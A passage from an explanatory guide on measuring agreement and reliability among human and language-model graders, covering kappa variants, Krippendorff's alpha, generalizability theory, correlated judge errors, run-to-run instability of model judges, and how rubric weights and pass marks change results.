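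That seems reasonable if the question is how often two instructors will give a student the same score, but it is a poor guide to whether they would notice the same unusual student. It is safest to publish the table of counts as well, since readers can calculate every coefficient here from the four numbers in a pass-or-fail table.

### Scores, panels and missing verdicts

Cohen's kappa is for two graders and unordered categories, so it treats a 4 against a 5 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) added a "provision for scaled disagreement or partial credit". The analyst gives each kind of disagreement a weight, then compares the weighted disagreement between the graders with the amount expected by chance. With quadratic weights, the most common choice for scores, a gap of one level has a weight of 1, a gap of two has 4 and a gap of four has 16.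 Weighted kappa suits scores and rubric levels, but the result depends on the weights, so a report should state them.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more graders using unordered categories. Its observed agreement is the share of grader pairs that agree, and it calculates the chance baseline from all the graders' pooled verdicts. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

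Krippendorff's alpha covers most of these cases with one formula. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the verdicts had no connection to the outputs. In the first exam, Dₒ is 0.15. Two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 differ 22% of the time, so Dₑ is 0.22 and alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.22, or 0.32.

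When graders give scores, the analyst counts large gaps as more disagreement than small ones, and this choice can change the result considerably. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five people who read newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's chances from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Not everyone rated every article, which alpha allows. Alpha is 0.48 if the four ratings are treated as unrelated labels, but 0.76 if their order is taken into account, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

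| Measure | Verdicts it suits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, any number of graders | High whenever one verdict is very common |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, two graders | Low when one verdict is very common |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered levels or scores, two graders | Depends on the weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories, three or more graders | Same prevalence effect as Cohen's |
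| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or scores, any number of graders, gaps allowed | Same prevalence effect, and depends on how gaps between scores count |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories where one verdict is very common | High even for a grader who never fails anything |

A study may need several of these measures. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with scientific misconduct. It reports Cohen's kappa for pairs of graders and Fleiss' kappa for its three human graders together. It uses AC1 to check whether its harmless prompts really were harmless, where nearly every verdict should be the same. Its two model judges agreed on 96.3% of responses, with a kappa of 0.94, so correcting for chance doesn't always lower the figure much.

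Measured agreement depends as much on which outputs are graded as on which coefficient is used. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, had three model judges score answers to Reddit questions from 1 to 5 and found an alpha of at least 0.85. But half of the answers had been deliberately paired with the wrong question as a test. Judges can easily agree that an answer about pets is a bad reply to a question about films, so alpha would probably have been lower if every answer had belonged to its question.

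### Seventy per cent agreement and a kappa of zero

In the Japanese benchmark, the two human graders agreed on 70% of GPT-5's answers to ten open-ended maths questions, but kappa was 0.00. Takami and colleagues attribute this to the prevalence effect, since the graders passed 85% of the answers on average.

The published figures are possible only if one grader passed all ten answers and the other passed seven. The chance baseline is then 1.0 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. When one grader gives every answer the same verdict, kappa is 0 however the other grader splits the answers between pass and fail.

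The high pass rate only partly explains the kappa of 0.00 for GPT-5. The graders also passed 85% of the answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but there they agreed on nine out of ten and kappa was 0.62. If the lenient grader had also failed one of the three disputed GPT-5 answers, that single change would have raised agreement to 80% and kappa to 0.41. With only ten answers, we can learn little about the graders from either value, and Takami and colleagues themselves call their estimates unstable.

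The order of the responses can accidentally have the same effect. RewardBench is a benchmark of paired responses, one of which is known to be better. Norman and colleagues found that the standard way of loading it puts the better response first in every pair, so the correct verdict is always "A" and every model judge gets a kappa of zero. After they randomized the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

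### The gap on MT-Bench

Norman, Rivera and Hughes also compared 21 model judges with people's verdicts on MT-Bench. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but this was only 0.51, while its verdicts matched the human ones 84.9% of the time. For all 21 judges, percentage agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa (multiplied by 100). The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement. They argue that when the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) are equally common, chance alone produces agreement about a third of the time.

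With a chance-agreement baseline of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775, not 0.51. A kappa of 0.51 would require a baseline of about 0.69. Even if graders never called a tie and chose A and B equally often, the baseline would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70.

A better explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues define exact match, their term for percent agreement, as excluding every comparison that people called a tie. They state no such exclusion for kappa, which they describe as a comparison with the human label set, and they list MT-Bench's verdicts as A, B or tie. So kappa appears to include the ties, which are hard for a judge to match.

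If the kappa of 0.51 is based on a chance baseline of one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on about 67% of all comparisons, including ties. Zheng and colleagues found a very similar rate for GPT-4 in 2023, 66% with ties included. Leaving out ties would then account for roughly half of the 34-point gap, and correcting for chance would account for the other half. This split is an estimate because the published tables don't give the number of ties.

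Ties among the human verdicts may not explain everything. On JudgeBench, for which the paper lists no tie verdict, the same judge has 96.4% exact match and a kappa of 0.84, which would require a chance-agreement baseline of 0.77. The two calculations must differ in some other way there. Balanced verdicts lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that they raise it. In the two exams above, the baseline was 0.78 when nearly everything passed and 0.50 when half did.

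Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure is still sound, but the claim that chance alone inflates agreement on MT-Bench by 34 points or more doesn't hold up. Showing the effect of chance requires calculating the raw and chance-corrected figures on the same comparisons. How to treat ties should depend on the use. The 85% figure is relevant to someone who only wants to know whether the judge picks the same winner as people when they see one, and the lower figure matters to someone who needs the judge to recognize when two answers are equally good.

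### Verbal bands

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word. The best-known scale comes from the biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Other authors use different cutoffs. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), a paper on the prevalence effect, counts any value above 0.6 as high agreement.

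Verbal labels for levels of agreement have the same problems as the coefficients they are based on. On Landis and Koch's scale, the verdicts in the first exam show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Small samples make the labels even less reliable. Changing one verdict would have raised the agreement between the two graders of GPT-5's maths answers from "slight" to "moderate".

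Hayes and Krippendorff say that the minimum acceptable alpha should depend on the research problem. They also calculate the probability that alpha would fall below a given minimum if the graders read every article instead of a sample. In their newspaper example, the estimate of 0.76 leaves about a 1% risk that the true value is below 0.70 but a 95% risk that it is below 0.80, so the same ratings could be good enough for a study that requires 0.70 but not for one that requires 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff call 0.76 modest, although Landis and Koch would call it substantial.

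Even a very high kappa may not be good enough when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a clinician fails 10 out of 100 replies to patients as dangerous, and a model judge fails eight of those and passes the other 92 replies. Kappa is 0.88, which is "almost perfect", but the judge has passed two dangerous replies. If it had instead caught all ten and wrongly failed two safe replies, kappa would be 0.90, which is nearly the same, although a hospital would regard the two judges very differently.

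### What agreement cannot show

None of these coefficients can detect a mistake that the graders share, as when the three graders passed the proof with the false claim about primes. Gwet's derivation of AC1 even assumes that a grader who is certain is also correct.

Low agreement is hard to interpret too. Zyska and colleagues describe two instructors who scored a student's proposal on whether it stated a clear research question. One gave it 1 out of 2 and the other gave it 0. Both noticed that the proposal set out broad goals but no research question, and they disagreed only about whether that deserved partial credit. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't distinguish this from a case where one instructor had skipped the page.

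## Reliability: how much a verdict depends on the grader and the occasion

When two graders give an essay different scores, a coefficient of agreement doesn't show why. One grader may be harsh with every essay, may have disliked this one in particular, or may have been tired and would score it differently tomorrow. These causes need different remedies, so reliability studies try to measure them separately.

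### Four reasons why scores differ

Suppose several graders score the same essays out of 10, and one essay averages 7. One grader's scores average a point lower than her colleagues', so we would expect her to give that essay a 6, but she gives it a 4. The two-point difference could come from her reaction to this essay, if she finds its argument weak, or from the occasion. We can't tell which from a single score. If she grades the essay again after forgetting her first mark and gives it another 4, her reaction is the better explanation.

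A score depends on the output, the grader's severity (how harshly they grade in general), the grader's reaction to that particular output, and the occasion. For a model judge, each run is a separate occasion, because the same model with the same instructions can give the same output different scores on different runs.

Generalizability theory applies this reasoning to a whole set of scores. It divides their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) among the sources of variation. Classical test theory, by contrast, combines all error into one term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. The analysis based on generalizability theory works best when every grader scores every output more than once. With only one run per judge, researchers can't separate a judge's reaction from random variation,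 so they can't calculate how noisy the judge is, according to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026).

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The last column below gives the standard deviation of each effect, or its typical size in points.

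| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, including its topic | 14,552 | 60% | 121 points |
| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | 17% | 64 points |
| Judge's reaction to the essay or topic | 3,716 | 15% | 61 points |
| Run | 1,877 | 8% | 43 points |

Repeating the grading reduces only the last of these. The first row measures what the twelve judges agree on, which may not be quality. If all twelve overrated long essays, that mistake would count as a real difference between essays.

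Comparisons between models have one more source of variation, because a model may answer the same question better on one attempt than on another. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates that, for each of five models, the choice of judge accounted for more variance than the model's repeated attempts did.

### Severity

Of Sunkavalli's twelve judges, the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. All twelve still had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about who gave them, so it's uncertain which judges are too harsh. The 219-point gap between these two judges doesn't depend on the human marks.

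A set of English essays offers a better comparison because two trained people had scored each one. On average, the two people differed in severity by about 1% of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient of eleven model judges was 15% to 33% of the range. Eleven graders will usually spread more widely than two, but using a measure that accounts for this, Sunkavalli still found 8 to 15 times as much variation in severity among the models as among the people.

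Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on Amazon's Nova Lite's. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human marks to estimate how harsh Nova Lite was and corrected its scores by that amount. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The correction removed the model's average harshness, but the model was still harsher on some essays than on others. On some sets of essays, severity also varied with the quality of the writing, so no single correction could fit every essay.

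A newer version of a judge can grade more strictly than the one it replaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would see its students' scores fall even if their writing hadn't changed. Scoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point difference, took about 100 essays.

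### One grader and a panel

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = V(outputs) / (V(outputs) + V(errors))

The errors include severity, reactions and the occasion. For a single run of one of Sunkavalli's judges, the ratio from the table is 14,552 / 24,193, or 0.60. If one judge scores all the essays and only their ranking matters, severity no longer counts as an error and the ratio is 0.72. A report should therefore state which ratio it uses.

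Averaging several graders makes the errors smaller. If the errors are unrelated, the error variance of a mean of k graders is V(errors) / k. This leads to the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of the mean from the reliability ρ of a single grader:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The ICC for a single professor was 0.58. For the mean of three professors, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 1.74 / 2.16, or about 0.81. For all 17 it gives 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96, which matches the figure Nagl reports for the panel's mean. Reaching 0.90 would take seven professors, so most of the gain in reliability comes from the first few.

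The 0.96 means that a second panel of 17 similar professors would give nearly the same average grades. Most students get a grade from only one professor, though, and the 0.96 doesn't show that they can rely on it.

German law exams have a similar problem. Fifteen or sixteen examiners marked each of 15 practice scripts on the 18-point scale, and Nagl reports that the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. This gap grows with the number of examiners, so it overstates how much two examiners typically disagree. If the marks roughly follow a bell curve, two examiners picked at random would differ by about two points on average.

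The Spearman–Brown formula can also estimate a single grader's reliability from a panel's, which helps when comparing panels of different sizes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same items. On MT-Bench, the panel reliability was 0.90 for the students and 0.63 for the models. The formula gives 0.43 for one student and 0.22 for one model. It gives about 0.82 for six students, so the difference in panel size explains less than half of the gap.

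### Why averaging has a limit

Spearman–Brown assumes that the graders' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that each grader's errors have variance s² and that the errors of any two graders have a correlation of r. The error variance of the mean of k graders is then:

s²(r + (1 − r) / k)

Averaging graders' verdicts leaves the shared part of the variance, r, unchanged and reduces only the rest. If r = 0.5, the average of five graders has 0.5 + 0.5 / 5, or 60%, of the variance of a single grader. With fifty graders the figure is 51%, and adding more graders can't bring it below 50%.

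A panel of k graders whose errors have correlation r has the same error variance as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent graders. Five graders with r = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Adding graders can't raise this number above 1 / r, which is two in this example.

The formula looks like Spearman–Brown, but here r is the correlation between the graders' errors, so a high value is bad. Spearman–Brown uses the correlation between their scores and treats a high value as good, on the assumption that the correlation comes from real differences between the outputs. If all the graders overrate the same essays, their scores will correlate well and Spearman–Brown will overstate their reliability. To find out how much of the correlation is shared error, we need something to check the scores against.

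Repeated runs of one model judge share most of their errors. In Sunkavalli's data, the judge's severity and reactions stay the same from run to run and together account for 81% of a single run's error variance. Averaging five runs would therefore leave about 84% of that variance, and no number of runs would bring it below 81%. Sunkavalli's comparison with trained raters on the English essays supports this. On three of the four essay sets, the best judge's scores, even averaged over three runs, were further from the human scores than two trained raters' scores were from each other.

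If a judge prefers the style of one of the models under test, adding questions to the benchmark doesn't help, because the preference will affect the judge's scores on the new questions too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* concludes that only adding more judges can reduce the effect.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

A panel of different models should do better than repeated runs of one model if the models make different mistakes. Several studies from 2026 measured how much their mistakes differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 combinations of model and instructions that checked product descriptions for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and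 Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses, and compared small models that anyone can download with some of the strongest commercial ones.

| Panel | Number of judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models with various instructions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
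| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Choosing models from different companies made only a modest difference. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a smaller gap, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

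Unanimous verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that if the judges had been independent and equally accurate, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. On that dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel. But identifying the best judge requires reference verdicts, and the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every one of its members.

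Ignoring shared errors can also make a result look statistically significant when it isn't. For example, a test might count ten judges' votes on 100 pairs of responses as 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared this kind of test with one that counts each pair once. In 28% of the samples they drew from one category of questions, the first test found a significant difference and the second didn't. For maths questions, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

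A good panel needs accurate judges as well as a low correlation, because the error variance also depends on s², the size of each judge's own errors. When Hossain and colleagues combined six commercial models with the five small models, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, more than any other panel they compared on the same questions. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three commercial models in the table reached 93.3% on their own.

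Those three models were right about 92% of the time on average, so voting added little. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would have been right 98% of the time.

However, part of their correlation may come from mistakes in the reference verdicts. Suppose three judges are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, but 3% of the reference verdicts are wrong. The judges will often be marked wrong together on those items, so they will appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong references hardly mattered for the ten small judges, but those judges were right only about 63% of the time. A few wrong references matter much more for judges that seldom make mistakes. The correlation of 0.56 is still well above 0.33, so wrong references probably don't explain all of it.

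People share errors too. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten of the 100 human labels for each sentence pair. These panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent graders, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable.

### How much a model judge changes between runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three downloadable models as judges, three times each with the same instructions and settings. They measured the agreement between each judge's three runs with Krippendorff's alpha. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with an article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the MT-Bench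 comparisons.

Taking the majority verdict of three runs improved accuracy on SummaC by one to three percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned off the random sampling of words, so that a judge would always give the same answer. They concluded that this made the judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak. Qwen 3 scored 79.2% without sampling and 79.4% in an average single run, and for all three models the drop was no larger than the normal variation between runs. Turning off sampling mainly removes the chance to improve accuracy by voting.

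In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran many more trials on fewer questions. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the trials went against the judge's most common verdict for that question, but the rate varied widely between questions. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight questions, while on another eight, more than 20% of its trials went against the majority.

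Yagubyan made the test hard on purpose by choosing pairs in which both answers were good. The order of the two answers also varied between trials, so some of the changes may come from a preference for the first or second position. At temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

On average, a majority vote over 11 runs was enough to match the majority verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability. For the less stable questions, even 50 runs could be too few. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the 50-run majority incorrect, but the experiment doesn't show that the majority was right.

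The same judges also scored each answer separately, with ICCs of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values seem low partly because the answers were so similar, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Random variation was only about 0.6 points. If answer quality had varied with a standard deviation of two points, the same random variation would have given an ICC of 0.92. So an ICC, like a coefficient of agreement, depends on the outputs as well as the judge.

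Unstable verdicts don't always change the overall result. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes two judges run at temperature 0 with a fixed model version. One of them still changed its verdict on about 2.9% of items, yet the same model won the comparison in all ten runs. The two models being compared differed clearly in strength, so a closer contest might have been less stable.

Small changes in the instructions can also affect reliability. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges three versions of the same prompt, one with a typo, one with an extra line break and one reworded. They used item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from exam answers, to estimate the quality of each output from its ratings. They then checked whether each judge's results stayed stable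 across the versions and whether at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality was signal rather than noise. When the judges rated the factual consistency of summaries, only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout met both requirements. When they rated how understandable some chat replies were, none met the 70% requirement.

In a follow-up test on the chat replies, Choi and colleagues found that a detailed rubric made all seven judges more stable across prompts, though the improvement was tiny for two of them. The rubric did little to reduce the noise.

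### The choice of scale

A grader who gives an answer 3.5 out of 5 should also give it 7 out of 10. Li and colleagues tested whether this holds, using 150 items from six benchmarks. Twelve students and six models scored every item on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They could give fractional scores, so the shorter scales were no less precise.

The average scores of the people and the models matched best on the 0 to 5 scale, with an ICC of 0.853, compared with 0.840 for 0 to 100 and 0.805 for 0 to 10. The lead over 0 to 100 is small, and the best scale varied by benchmark. It was 0 to 10 on MT-Bench and 0 to 100 on a benchmark about whether sentences have similar meanings. For a new task, 0 to 5 seems a sensible first choice, but it is worth trying another scale on a sample that people have graded.

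Each model's own scores also varied with the scale. When a model scored moral choices on all three scales, its converted scores agreed almost perfectly, with an average ICC of 0.96. On MT-Bench's open-ended questions, the average was only 0.74. Scores for open-ended answers may therefore not be comparable between studies that used different scales, even after conversion to percentages.

Choi and colleagues studied the number of levels on the scale rather than how well the judges matched people. On the chat replies, scales with five or seven levels raised every judge's share of signal from 66–77% to at least 90%. Seven levels gave almost no gain over five and made most judges less stable when the prompt changed.

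### People who grade the same work twice

It is hard to say whether people are more consistent than model judges, because researchers rarely ask the same person to grade an output twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that in existing benchmarks, several people may grade an output, but each does so only once.

The evidence from schools is old. *What We Know About Grading* summarizes a 1925 study by Hulten in which English teachers marked five compositions twice and 20% changed between pass and fail. In a 1930 study by Eells, teachers re-marked three geography and two history answers. Their reliability was low, and they were most consistent about one very poor paper. Similarly, Yagubyan found that judges were stable on some questions and close to guessing on others.

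The 20% is not directly comparable with any of the figures for models. A small change in score can turn a pass into a fail, or the reverse, for a composition near the pass mark. A teacher may also remember the first mark, while a model starts each run afresh. A fair test would have people and model judges grade the same outputs twice, with a long enough gap for the people to forget their first verdicts.

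## Rubrics: grading against written criteria

A rubric replaces the broad question of how good an output is with smaller questions that a grader can answer one at a time. Mark schemes for exams and the Code of Points in gymnastics work the same way. According to Nagl, legal benchmarks have converged since 2025 on a single design, in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a model checks the answers against it.

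### The parts of a rubric

Each criterion in a rubric has either a yes-or-no answer or several levels. In one FrontierScience rubric, a model earns a full point for explaining that the usual synthesis of a family of ring-shaped compounds gives chemists little control over certain positions in the molecule. It earns half a point if it mentions limitations but doesn't focus on those positions. A criterion's weight is the number of points it can add. A negative criterion subtracts points, usually for a harmful statement. A rule then combines the verdicts into a total, and the rubric may set a pass mark for that total.

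A rubric like this is analytic, because the grader gives a verdict on each criterion. A holistic rubric describes several levels of overall quality, for instance "accurate and clear, with minor omissions", and the grader picks the description that fits best. Like an overall score, this is quick but doesn't show the grader's reasons. However, it lets the grader consider strengths and weaknesses that only appear in the output as a whole.

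Rubrics also differ in how many tasks they cover. The 36 criteria that Zyska and colleagues use for research proposals are general, so instructors can apply them to any topic in the course. The researchers derived them from 18 university guides and from their department's experience with over 100 earlier proposals. A task-specific rubric lists what the answer to one task should contain, so somebody has to write a new one for every task, which takes a lot of time. Each item in PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, took about three hours of an expert's time, including the rubric.

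### A rubric for the warfarin reply

Here are two replies to the warfarin patient:

- Reply A: "Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely while you're on warfarin. Ring your doctor or pharmacist before you take any."
- Reply B: "Don't worry, a sore back is common and usually passes. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely with warfarin, so try a heat pack, and mention your back at your next check-up."

The rubric below has five criteria and two possible sets of weights.

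| Criterion | First weights | Second weights | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Tells the patient to contact a clinician or pharmacist before taking any | 4 | 2 | yes | no |
| Suggests another way to ease the pain | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| Is reassuring in tone | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| Says that it's fine to take ibuprofen anyway | −6 | −6 | no | no |
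| Total with the first weights | | | 8 | 6 |
| Total with the second weights | | | 6 | 8 |

If the pass mark is 7, A passes and B fails with the first weights, and the reverse happens with the second. Graders who agree on every yes and no in the table could still report opposite results if they use different weights.

Both replies mention bleeding, so the weight of that criterion doesn't affect which one wins. If w₂, w₃ and w₄ are the weights of the next three criteria, A beats B exactly when

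w₂ > w₃ + w₄

Anyone who prefers the second weights must therefore think that a heat pack and a kind tone together matter more than a phone call before the first tablet. People can argue about that, but the first weights look better if the purpose is to keep patients safe.

Some rankings don't depend on the weights. A reply that did everything A does and also suggested a heat pack would beat A as long as that suggestion earned any points. Anyone who publishes a ranking of models can try several reasonable sets of weights and report which models change rank.

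### Rules for the total

When the total is a simple sum, a criterion is essential for passing only if its weight is greater than the difference between the maximum score and the pass mark. In the warfarin rubric, that difference is 3 points. With the first weights, a reply that leaves out either the bleeding or the phone call scores at most 6 and fails. With the second, a reply can leave out the phone call and still pass. FrontierScience also has a maximum of 10 and a pass mark of 7, so a solution can miss any three one-point items, however important they are, and still count as a success.

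Negative criteria have the same difficulty. Suppose a reply meets all four positive criteria but ends with "if it really hurts, two tablets will be fine". It scores 4 and fails if the penalty is 6 points, but a penalty of 3 lets it pass with a score of 7, although it is the most dangerous of the replies discussed here.

One way to avoid this is to make a criterion a condition for earning any points. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, studied a German assessment that works like this. Students of economics and medicine search the web and write a short answer to a practical question. Raters first decide whether the student made a serious attempt, and if not, every other criterion gets the lowest value.

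The strictest rule is to require every criterion. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, compared this with partial credit on 615 questions from business-school cases:

| Model | Average share of criteria met | Answers meeting every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

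Both columns cover the same answers. The all-or-nothing figures are low partly because longer rubrics are harder to meet in full. If a model had an 88.4% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all of them 48% of the time on a rubric with six criteria, but only 23% of the time with twelve. Patel and colleagues think partial credit is often fairer for subjective questions, where many instructors would accept an answer that misses one point.

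A total is also hard to define when some criteria don't apply. Nagl gives the example of a legal problem where step A is worth four points and step B six, but B arises only if the candidate decides A in a certain way. A candidate who decides A the other way, for good reasons, never reaches B. Dividing by ten limits that candidate to 40%, while dividing by four gives full marks for a shorter piece of work. Neither calculation is obviously fair, so the examiner has to choose a rule. The addition is best left to a program, since language models sometimes add points incorrectly.

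### How benchmarks build and check their rubrics

The check on HealthBench's model judge, GPT-4.1, used 34 of what the benchmark calls consensus criteria. Nagl reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on these about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the judge can apply those criteria. It does not show how well the judge applies criteria written for a single conversation, or whether the physicians who wrote the criteria chose the right ones.

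PaperBench, also from OpenAI, tests whether models can replicate published AI research. This task is too large for a short list of criteria, so the criteria form a tree. The whole replication is at the top, its parts, such as individual experiments, are below it, and at the bottom are single requirements that a grader marks as pass or fail. Each part's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it, so a requirement's share of the final score is the product of the weights on the path to the top. If an experiment counts for half of the replication and a requirement counts for a fifth of the experiment, that requirement is worth a tenth of the total.

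For the research half of FrontierScience, 45 scientists wrote problems, each with a ten-point rubric. At least two other specialists reviewed each problem, and they and the writers dropped it if they could not agree. This produced more than 200 problems, and OpenAI published 60 of them. Wang and colleagues had asked for problems on which 7 or 8 points would mean a successful solution. The writers also dropped or reworked problems on which OpenAI's models scored highly, so Wang and colleagues expect the benchmark to be somewhat biased against those models.

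The closest successor to HealthBench from 2026 is *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). 141 physicians prepared its 2,500 clinical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. In a pilot, shorter rubrics missed important content and longer ones spread the grading over minor details. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case. All criteria count equally, and the researchers concede that this ignores how serious different mistakes are.

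ClinConsensus also shows how hard it is to set a pass mark. The researchers asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers. On average, these answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, so the researchers set the threshold at 10. A model's answer gets no credit if it meets fewer than 10 criteria, and the credit increases from 10 upwards. But the physicians' median was 9, so at least half of their answers would have received no credit.

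The eleven models in the study met between 40% and 52% of the criteria, compared with 34% for the physicians. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5.1 graded the models and people graded the physicians. The models may have scored higher because they were more thorough, or because the rubrics list everything a good answer could contain, including things a competent physician would leave out because the patient doesn't need them.

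### What rubrics do to agreement

Human graders agree more when they use written criteria. Nagl cites an experiment by Strecker and colleagues with a German mock exam in public law, in which the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a points scheme and 2.94 with one. On the Thai bar exam, three examiners who used an official scale had an alpha of only 0.36 overall, but 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. Graders with the same rubric can still differ in severity and interpret a criterion differently.

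Rubrics usually help model judges as well. Al Zubaer and colleagues tested model judges on 87 German law scripts, and Nagl reports their agreement with the human grades as weighted kappas. Adding a sample solution and a grading scheme raised kappa from 0.31 to 0.60 for criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 for public law. The grading scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did. However, the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders, so it is worth testing a rubric with the judge that will use it.

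A grader may not need to give a verdict on each criterion. Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 scripts from four American law exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used a short form of the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had no rubric. On these exams, telling the model what a good answer contained improved its agreement with the professors, but asking it to score every element separately brought no further improvement.

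On the form of the verdicts, Nagl concludes that yes-or-no items agree better with experts than finer levels do. Part of this improvement is an illusion. Suppose two graders rate the urgency of five replies from 0 to 4:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Second grader | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

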